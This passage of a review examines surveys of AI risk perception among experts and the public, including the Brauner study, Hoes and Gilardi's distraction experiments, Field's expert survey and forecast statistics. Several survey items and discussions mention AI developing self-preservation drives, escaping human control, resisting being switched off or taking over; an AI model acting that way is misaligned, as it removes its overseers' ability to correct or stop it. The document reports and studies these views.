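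Another approach is to analyse one hazard at a time, which leaves only the differences between people. *Credible Threat* did this for pandemic coronavirus and for climate change, and the usual factors did not clearly reappear for either. For climate change, the items about how well people know the risk loaded on the same factor as dread and morality. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008), however, reports that two factors, catastrophic potential and exposure, can also describe individual participants. Researchers therefore can't assume that dread and unfamiliarity are the dimensions on which people disagree about AI, and have to check this with each person's answers.

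### Seventy-one predictions about AI

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) used the psychometric approach to compare academic AI experts with the German public. The journal *AI & Society* later published it as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026).

The public sample had 1,100 people and roughly matched the German population in age, gender, region and social status. The researchers recruited the experts by contacting about 450 AI researchers and asking them to forward the invitation. They received 119 usable responses, 77 of them from Germany. Just over half of the expert sample described themselves as "well-informed" or as having basic knowledge, not as experts.

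Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 predictions about AI in ten years, for example, that it will create many jobs or consider humans a threat. They rated how likely each prediction was, how risky it would be for them personally and for society, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall if it came true. Brauner and colleagues dropped the rating of risk to society because it correlated strongly with personal risk. They converted the other ratings to a scale from −100 to 100.

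On average, the experts rated the predictions as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Both groups gave them a negative overall value, averaging −4 among the experts and −20 among the public.

People who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts, so a single favourable or unfavourable attitude towards AI would explain the public's answers better than the experts'. Both figures warrant some caution because participants rated different predictions, and someone who happened to be given several frightening ones would seem pessimistic.

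Brauner and colleagues then used each person's average ratings of risk and benefit to predict the overall value that person gave to AI. Risk and benefit together explained 82% of the variance in value among the public and 55% among the experts. When a person rated benefit 10 points higher, the predicted value was 7.0 points higher for the public and 6.2 points higher for the experts. When a person rated risk 10 points higher, the predicted value was 3.6 points lower for the public and 2.0 points lower for the experts. Benefit therefore counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts.

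The researchers conclude that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does, which holds for differences between people but not for differences between the 71 predictions. Across the predictions, 10 extra points of risk went with a fall in value of 4.8 points among experts and 5.0 among the public, so the two groups gave risk about the same weight when judging one prediction against another.

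The two groups broadly agreed about which predictions were more likely (their average ratings of the 71 predictions had a correlation of 0.73) and agreed even more about which were desirable (0.86). But they differed sharply on some of the predictions that matter most in arguments about AI risk. The table gives their average likelihood ratings.

| In ten years, AI... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
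| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 |
| improves our health | 69 | 20 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 |

Some of the gap on extinction may come from how the public used the scale. People who are unsure often choose answers near the middle, which pulls a group's average towards zero. The public's average likelihood ratings ranged only from −46 to 69, while the experts' ranged from −76 to 91. A preference for middle answers can't explain the gap on loss of control, because the experts thought it more unlikely than likely and the public thought it more likely than not. The experts' averages are also less certain than the public's, because each expert rated 15 predictions, which left only about 25 experts rating each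 prediction.

The ratings of overall value raise a more serious doubt about validity. Participants had to assume that each prediction came true, yet the public rated misuse by criminals (−66) as worse than the destruction of humanity (−43), and so did the experts (−92 and −81). Some people may have refused to take extinction seriously or answered too quickly. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such short scenarios capture emotional reactions more than careful weighing of outcomes.

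The risk ratings also seem to mix how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. The experts rated the destruction of humanity as a smaller personal risk (31) than AI knowing everything about them (74), presumably because they thought extinction very unlikely. A low rating for extinction could therefore come from an expert who finds it implausible or from one who is indifferent to it.

### Opposites, separate concerns or one general worry

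In the table, the experts were much surer than the public that AI would favour some groups of people over others, and much surer that it wouldn't destroy humanity. These are averages for two groups, so they don't show whether a person who worries more about present harms such as bias worries less about extinction. The pattern could reverse when one compares individuals, as in the example with Dina and Farah.

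To find out how worries about two kinds of AI harm are related, researchers need the same people to rate both. If the worries are opposite ends of one dimension, the ratings will be strongly negatively correlated. A correlation near zero would mean they are separate dimensions, and a very high positive correlation would mean they are the same worry. A moderate positive correlation would fit two narrower dimensions that share a general factor.

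Public arguments are a poor guide to which of these is true. Suppose 40% of people worry about both present harms and extinction, 40% worry about neither, 10% worry only about present harms and 10% worry only about extinction. The correlation between the two worries would be 0.6. But the two smallest groups would have the most to argue about, and anyone who listened mainly to them would think that people who have one worry tend not to have the other.

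The available surveys suggest that worries about different AI risks are positively correlated. Clearer Thinking's 16 questions about AI concerns, for example, produced one dominant factor. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of Americans, eight items about specific uses of AI, including a robot doctor recommending cancer treatment, AI threatening the respondent's job and scams using AI-generated calls, had an alpha of 0.87, which implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between items. People who worry about one everyday harm evidently tend to worry about others too, but this doesn't settle whether they also tend to worry about extinction.

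*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes a better-suited survey, in which 120 AI experts and 400 US voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks ranging from discrimination to existential threats. Such data could also show whether people fall into groups with different combinations of worries, but researchers have seldom looked for these groups. According to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), work on the subject almost always studies how variables relate across a whole sample.

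### Whether headlines about extinction crowd out other worries

Critics often claim that warnings about extinction distract people from the harms AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The claim that warnings distract people is about cause and effect, so a correlation between the two concerns can't test it. People who worry more about extinction could also worry more about bias, even if each new article about extinction made its readers care a little less about bias.

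Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people recruited through the online survey site Prolific. Each person took part in only one experiment. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

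Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate risks, and the third's were about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

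Participants then rated AI's capability of causing each kind of outcome. This question mixed up several things, so participants in the second experiment separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Participants in the third experiment answered all three questions. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

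| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| Capability of causing existential risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| Capability of causing immediate risks (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Capability of causing immediate risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

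The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of immediate risks also rose in six of the seven estimates, though most of the rises were too small to distinguish from chance. If the headlines had crowded out other concerns, these ratings should have fallen.

The exception was in the second study, where the perceived impact of immediate risks fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a change that narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). The larger third study found a slight rise, and its margins of error make a fall of more than about 0.2 points in either likelihood or impact unlikely. Together, the two studies do not rule out a small effect on how serious present harms seem, but it would be much weaker than the critics' claim suggests.

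Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the potential impact of the two as roughly equal. This resembles the odd ratings in the German survey and suggests that many people give similar scores to all outcomes that sound serious, even when some are far worse than others.

Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, in which existential and immediate risks loaded on different factors. They conclude that the two are distinct constructs. This is good evidence that people don't have a single, undivided worry about AI, but the article doesn't give the correlation between the factors, and distinct factors can still be closely related. The gap in perceived likelihood could also have helped to separate the factors, because items can load on different factors partly because more people endorse some than others.

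The experimental results suggest that the two worries overlap. In the first study, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability for immediate harm almost two thirds as much as ratings of its capability for existential harm. In the third study, the figure was about half. One explanation is that alarming news makes people more worried about AI in general, which affects their answers about every danger. But the control group read nothing, so we can't rule out a simpler explanation, that reading any five articles about powerful AI makes it seem more capable.

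*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems. Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years. People can also rate every danger a 10, but their time and money are limited.

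Surveys can make people choose between risks by limiting how many they can pick. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three areas, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 27% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation followed at 24%, then disinformation at 22%, with loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities just behind. If the experts had picked at random, each area would have got 12.5%. Their concerns were therefore spread widely, with no sign that most experts had focused on either present harms or catastrophe. The percentages don't show which areas the same experts chose together, and the limit of three picks would itself lower the correlations between choices.

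Many critics worry more about institutions than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulation.

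*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version of the institutional argument, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and so draws attention away from present harms. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led more people to worry about existential risk. It concedes that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation instead. A survey experiment can't settle this dispute, because researchers would need to track how legislators, regulators and funders divided their time and money between the two kinds of risk before and after talk of extinction became common.

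## Opinion surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers can ask about subjects that attitude scales for the public leave out, such as whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI and when anyone should build AGI. The survey most relevant to the structure of the disagreement is a small one in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, for which Field (2025) asked 111 experts to rate nine statements about AI. Field concluded that experts cluster into two worldviews, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

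### Field's sample and statements

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field carried out the study. The survey defined AGI as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

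The statements came from interviews in which Vael Gates presented AI experts with the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their reactions. Field transcribed 42 of these conversations, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and turned the top nine into statements. They therefore reflect points that experts raised themselves, an advantage over quizzes whose makers chose the axes. But none of the nine is about governments, so the survey can't test Heninger's suspicion that people who are pessimistic about alignment are also pessimistic about governance.

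Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share who agreed and the average rating in each profession.

| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
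| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
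| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The column for safety researchers needs care because its averages seem to come from only seven people. Each average is a whole number of sevenths (1.57, for example, is 11/7 rounded). The industry averages fit a group of 14 in the same way. The shares that Field gives for each profession fit a total of 86 respondents better than 111, probably because some people left the survey before that question.

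Even so, the safety researchers' views on some points are clear. Their average of 1.29 means that at least five of the seven strongly disagreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. They were only slightly more inclined than everyone else to agree that AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation. The industry respondents were the most likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but also the least likely to think that safety work wastes time. If the professions differed only in their overall level of worry, they should come in the same order on every statement. They don't, although with groups this small a minor reversal could easily be due to chance.

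### Two clusters of items, not two camps

According to Field, people with the "tool" view think AIs will have no goals of their own, catastrophic risks are overstated, and an off switch will always work. They also want AGI sooner. People with the "agent" view expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

The main evidence is a network diagram of five of the nine statements, plus respondents' preferred timing for AGI. Field chose those five because they had the strongest correlations, and drew a line between two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. That rule can make one dimension look like two worldviews. Suppose respondents differ systematically only in how worried they are, and each statement has a loading of 0.6 or −0.6 on worry. The three "tool" statements then correlate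 with one another at 0.36, as do the two "agent" statements, and each "tool" statement correlates with each "agent" statement at −0.36. Applied literally, the rule draws no line for −0.36 because it is below 0.25, so the diagram shows two separate clusters. If strong negative correlations also count, all five statements form one cluster.

Either way, these are clusters of items. Field reports no factor analysis and no latent class analysis.

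Many respondents don't fit neatly into either of Field's worldviews. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is part of the "agent" view, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, which is part of the "tool" view. Assuming the same people rated both statements, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can think the danger is exaggerated in public and still want engineers to take it seriously.

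The spread of the answers also counts against a sharp split. The standard deviations for the nine statements run from 1.03 to 1.32. The standard deviation would be 2 if half the respondents strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, and 1.41 if the answers were spread evenly over the five options. The results therefore rule out two large camps at opposite extremes, but not two milder ones, because a sample divided equally between "agree" and "disagree" would have a standard deviation of 1.

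Some respondents hold a third position. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one replied that the pressing danger is unethical corporations, not an evil AI. Another pointed to slow structural harms, such as fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Field's "tool" view combines a belief about what AI is with a belief about how dangerous it is, but these respondents could easily regard AI as a tool and still be very worried about it.

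Answers to the statement about moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, had little correlation with answers to the other statements. This raises a similar doubt, because Field describes the "agent" view as seeing future AIs as more like species than tools, and someone who saw them that way might be expected to care about their welfare. The result suggests that the "agent" cluster is mainly about danger and not a broader conception of what AI is. Field adds that support for the statement was similar across professions, but the safety researchers' average was a full point higher than the academics'.

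Preferred timing is more closely tied to beliefs about danger. Field asked when people should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about the off switch 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted it rated it 1.8. Beliefs about risk and strategy are correlated here, though neither necessarily causes the other.

### How much safety researchers add to the correlations

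Safety researchers are 9.3% of the sample, but their answers differ so much that they could create correlations between statements by themselves. They rated "risks are overstated" 1.70 points lower than academics did, and "we can always turn off AIs" 1.64 points lower. These gaps contribute 0.093 × 0.907 × 1.70 × 1.64, or about 0.235, to the covariance between the two statements, using the covariance formula for two groups. The statements' standard deviations are 1.19 and 1.32, so this amounts to a correlation of 0.235 / (1.19 × 1.32), or about 0.15.

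The calculation assumes that everyone else answered like the academics, who made up two thirds of the sample. If the two statements had an overall correlation of 0.25, the minimum for drawing a line between them, their correlation within each group would be about 0.12. With an overall correlation of 0.40, it would be about 0.29.

For every other pair among the five statements, the gap between safety researchers and academics contributes 0.08 or less, which is too little to produce a link in the network. Most of the links must therefore also exist among people who don't work on safety.

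The calculation does weaken the case for treating the correlations as fixed facts about AI experts. Field recruited most of the safety researchers separately, through the fellowship, so their share of the sample depended on that recruitment. If their share had been twice as large and the differences between the groups had stayed the same, the gap alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.24, almost enough for a line. The gap is also based on about seven people, so a different set of safety researchers could have changed it noticeably.

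A structural analysis of the individual answers would be worth doing because it could show whether a single dimension of worry fits the nine items reasonably well. A researcher could compare one-factor and two-factor models, allow for respondents' tendency to agree with statements, and repeat the analysis without the safety researchers. But about 100 people are too few to identify camps reliably.

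### Does unfamiliarity explain the sceptics?

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety:

- the alignment problem, which 47% knew well or fairly well;
- scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are (23%);
- instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on (21%);
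- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed (8%).

The survey found that 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The abstract reports this as the share who had heard of it, which makes the experts look less informed than they were.

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variance in that belief. Other comparisons look more striking but can rest on few people. Of the about 20 to 25 people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% (three or four people) agreed that people can always turn off AIs, compared with 41% of the rest.

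Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers complicate the comparison too, since they both know the terms and worry about the risks. If we assume that they scored two points higher than academics on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and that familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.4, the gap alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17. On those assumptions, most of the −0.23 correlation could come from one small profession.

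While 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI. At least some respondents must therefore have reached that conclusion without studying the idea under its technical name.

A short experiment in the survey tested whether reading about AI safety changes minds. Each participant read one of four passages:

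- the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment;
- Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies;
- a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner;
- a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that mentions neither AGI nor extinction.

Participants then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effects and no significant difference between the passages. Field takes this resistance as evidence that people hold robust and coherent worldviews. The result fits less well with the idea that sceptics simply haven't encountered the arguments. Both interpretations are uncertain, though, because only 87 people continued past the passages, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes of reading is a weak intervention.

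Converse's idea of learning "what goes with what" suggests that the familiarity questions would be better used to check whether answers correlate more strongly among people who know the safety literature. Field's data include the questions needed for that comparison but too few people who know the literature.

### What researchers say worries them most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) ran a much larger survey, inviting nearly 100,000 authors of AI-related preprints. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses 4,260 responses, about three quarters of them from people in universities or research organisations. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Participants answered in their own words, and the team assigned each answer to up to three of 51 categories.

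RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the survey team's own summary, is subtitled "Our survey suggests not". In the survey, malicious use led with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the 3.4% counts only the researchers who put extinction first, not everyone who worries about it. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of flooding elections with misinformation might well name misinformation. Many of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and people with that view could have answered the UCL question with misinformation or job losses.

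The figure also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. Disempowerment included an answer about humans losing their power as AI becomes more capable. Together with existential risk, these categories come to at most 12%, slightly more than malicious use. Combining categories can also raise the share for everyday worries. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Under any of these groupings, most researchers' greatest worry was something other than an AI out of control.

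One respondent, whose answer the team categorized under malicious use, rejected the idea of a rogue superintelligence and feared how people will deploy much "more 'stupid' AI for their own benefit". This view, that AI is a tool and a serious danger because of who uses it, is missing from Field's two worldviews.

Answers that name only one worry are unsuitable for structural analysis. Choosing one worry excludes the others, so worries correlate negatively even if they are unrelated. For instance, if no answer mentioned both malicious use and existential risk, the two would correlate at about −0.06 purely because people had to choose.

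The same survey has more promising questions. Participants said how far they agreed that AGI is inevitable, that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, that the public worries too much, that advanced models should be open source, and that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. More than 4,000 people answered these questions, and a researcher could use their answers to look for both dimensions and camps. But the analysis could not include P(doom) or timelines, because the team deliberately avoided asking for forecasts.

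### The same belief behind hope and fear

In the UCL survey, about 51% of researchers thought AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not). They were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

A general factor of doom would not predict that combination. If belief in AGI were part of a single pessimistic outlook, believers should tend to want to slow down. The believers may include a small group that fears AGI and a larger one that is eager for it. This split would resemble the one between the extinction and dominance doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe, which share a timeline but disagree about the danger. Testing this explanation requires knowing whether the believers who fear extinction are different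 people from those who want speed, which can't be determined from the separate percentages.

Existential worry was named by 5% of those who agreed that AGI is inevitable and 1% of those who disagreed. Across these two groups, the figures imply a weak correlation of about 0.10. Because so few people named the risk, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.13 even if all of them had thought AGI inevitable. Asking each person to rate their worry about extinction would have allowed a higher correlation.

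Of the researchers who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of those who did. Differences by profession and gender were smaller: 7% of researchers in firms named hype, compared with 4% of those elsewhere, and 8% of women named bias, compared with 4% of men. Most members of each group named some other worry, so none of the groups looks like a camp.

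### Profiles of AI scientists

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) made the most direct search for camps among AI scientists. They used latent profile analysis to sort 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI, and compared them with the public (summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues).

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
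| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists is ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits in AI. This is evidence against any account that divides experts into optimists and pessimists. It is also consistent with results from attitude scales for the general public, which show that positive and negative attitudes are only loosely related.

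Profile analysis divides even smooth variation into groups, so the five profiles may not be five kinds of scientist. Their names seem to describe different combinations of perceived risk and benefit. The indifferent profile would contain only about five of the 2,352 scientists, so it is hardly a camp among them, though it may be one among the public. The sample is large enough for a researcher to settle whether the profiles are distinct kinds by fitting factor models and mixture models to the same answers and comparing them with the five profiles. Even then, the result would describe general views of risk and benefit, not beliefs about alignment or timelines.

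### Slowing down

Different beliefs about strategy are easy to confuse when surveys ask about the speed of AI development. In 2024, the UCL survey asked whether people should develop AI as quickly as possible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

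The two questions measure different things. A researcher who is happy with the present pace would reject both "as quickly as possible" and a slowdown. The newer figure combines people who want to go a little slower with people who want to stop, and those two groups could disagree sharply about the risk. It is also a headline result from a news report, which is a weaker basis for comparison than a full set of questions and answers. One combined percentage can't show the structure of the disagreement, which would require also asking the same researchers about their timelines and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

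In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Someone could want the ability to slow down without favouring a slowdown now, so this shared position can hide disagreement. The signatories' comments differ in emphasis. Ilya Sutskever expects enormous benefits, including cures for diseases, and wants the tools ready before anyone needs them. Shengjia Zhao warns that the effort has to be international and that a bad version could make things worse.

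A petition is also a poor substitute for a survey because it records only agreement. The recorded answers don't vary, so they can't be correlated with anything, and nobody can tell how many of the employees who didn't sign opposed it, never saw it or feared for their jobs.

### Disagreement among people who work on AI safety

Almost everyone who works on existential risk thinks the risk is serious, so their disagreements show what people still dispute when they largely agree on that. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey and agreed to make the results public. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

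Most answers were in the lower part of that range, with the largest number between 20% and 29%. A second, smaller cluster was at 50% and above, including nine people who gave 70% or more. The second cluster could reflect a more pessimistic camp, but people also like round numbers such as 50%, and a sample of 59 will often have a cluster or two by chance.

Part of the spread in answers came from differences in how respondents interpreted the question. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future in which people deliberately hand power to a successor species that keeps many human values. Two people who expected the same events could therefore have given very different probabilities.

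The group agreed much more closely about timelines. Respondents gave the year by which they thought there was a 50% chance of AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median was 2033, and half of the answers lay between 2031 and 2036. Those who expected it sooner tended to give a higher risk, which fits Kokotajlo's argument about having less time to prepare, but the correlation was only −0.25. With 59 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to just above zero.

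Timelines correlate weakly with P(doom) in this sample, partly because the respondents' timelines are so similar. Few people who expect AGI in the 22nd century are likely to become leaders in AI safety, and a correlation shrinks when a sample covers only a narrow range. Within this group, knowing someone's timeline would tell you little about their P(doom), but the result doesn't establish how strongly the two are linked among AI researchers in general.

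Timelines were more informative about priorities. Respondents said whether the field should direct more or fewer resources to several problems. On the danger that misaligned AI takes over, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer, so the overall average was close to "no change". Respondents disagreed much less about the danger that people use AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for that problem.

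These answers are hard to interpret as views about how serious each danger is. A person may want less money for misaligned AI because they think other problems are more neglected. Some respondents may also have assumed that more money for one problem means less for another, while others may have favored more money for nearly every problem. Favoring more for nearly everything would make all the items correlate positively and could produce a false general factor.

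Respondents could also choose up to three sub-fields, out of 14, that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and US-China relations were among the most popular choices. Only 15% chose technical safety research, fewer than the 21% expected if everyone had picked three at random. People who broadly agree that AI could be catastrophic thus disagree mostly about which catastrophe to prevent and how.

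One critic of the survey named five schools of thought among people concerned about existential risk. They centre on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a pessimistic research group; the campaign to pause AI; academic machine learning; the study of social and multi-agent risks; and the AI company Anthropic. One attendee of the summit thought about half of these schools were decently represented there. A researcher with access to the individual answers could check whether members of the same school gave similar combinations of timelines, risks and priorities. But 59 people divided among five schools would average about 12 per school, too few to identify the schools from the answers alone.

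In a community this small, the answers may also depend on who asks the questions. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the person who ran the survey acknowledged that working at MIRI might have affected the results. A commenter guessed that the results differed from other estimates because of a mix of chance, publicity that favoured lower figures elsewhere, and respondents knowing who had sent the questions. If some respondents shift all their answers towards what they think the sender believes, those answers will correlate with one another, and researchers could mistake that correlation for evidence of a general factor of doom.

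## Probability forecasts from expert panels

P(doom) and timelines are forecasts, and several recent panels have asked experts for exact numbers instead of agreement ratings. An answer of "10%" is less ambiguous than "somewhat disagree". But probabilities are often badly skewed, people round them, and the laws of probability force some answers to correlate regardless of the respondent's outlook.

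### Why raw percentages mislead

Forecasts within a panel can differ by several orders of magnitude. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which domain experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the 5th percentile of their answers was about 0.0001% and the 95th was 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero.

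On a percentage scale, 0.1% and 10% are about 10 points apart, while 10% and 50% are 40 points apart. Yet the first two answers differ by a factor of a hundred and the other two by a factor of five. An ordinary correlation therefore depends mostly on the few people who give high numbers. A common remedy is to convert each probability *p* to log odds:

log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Converting to log odds turns 0.1% into −6.9, 10% into −2.2 and 50% into 0, so the gap between 0.1% and 10% is now about twice as large as the gap between 10% and 50%. An invented example shows how much the choice of scale can matter.

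| Person | Chance of an AI takeover | Chance of a pandemic made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gita | 0.1% | 10% |
| Hugo | 0.5% | 2% |
| Ines | 2% | 0.5% |
| Jonas | 10% | 0.1% |
| Kim | 50% | 50% |

Among the first four people, those who give a takeover a higher probability give a pandemic a lower one. Kim thinks both are quite likely. The raw percentages correlate at 0.94, but nearly all of that correlation comes from Kim's answers. The log odds correlate at only 0.16, and the ranks (each person's place in the order from lowest to highest) at 0, so the high correlation between raw percentages is weak evidence for a general factor of doom.

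Log odds have their own problem, because they make the gap between one in a million and one in ten thousand about twice the gap between 10% and 50%, though the people who gave the two tiny numbers may both mean "no". They also magnify rounding at the low end. Rounding 47% to 50% moves an answer by 0.12 on the log-odds scale, but rounding 0.4% to 1% moves it by 0.9. Ranks avoid the first problem and can include answers of exactly 0%, but they don't show how far apart people are. A correlation is more convincing if it holds on both scales.

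### Correlations that logic requires

Some forecasts can't vary independently. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers points out that someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% within 100 years should put it at 5% or more for all time. A catastrophe caused by AI also can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause, and AGI by 2030 can't be more likely than AGI by 2050. Forecasts for several dates will tend to form a factor of their own if a factor analysis treats them as separate items.

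Negative correlations can also be logically necessary. When people divide 100% among three scenarios, every point they add to one has to come from the others. If the three probabilities have equal variance, their average pairwise correlation is −0.5.

For AI risk, the most important constraint is the product rule. If only AGI could cause the catastrophe in question, then:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given AGI by then)

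Suppose two people agree that AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but one thinks AGI is 90% likely by 2100 and the other thinks it is 30% likely. Their P(doom)s would be 9% and 3%, a threefold difference, even though they agree about how dangerous AGI would be.

Two more people also put AGI at 90% and 30% but think it has only a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so their P(doom) figures are 0.9% and 0.3%. Across all four people, beliefs about whether AGI will arrive are unrelated to beliefs about how dangerous it would be. But the probability of AGI still correlates at 0.43 with the log odds of P(doom), and a researcher who expected no correlation might attribute it to mood.

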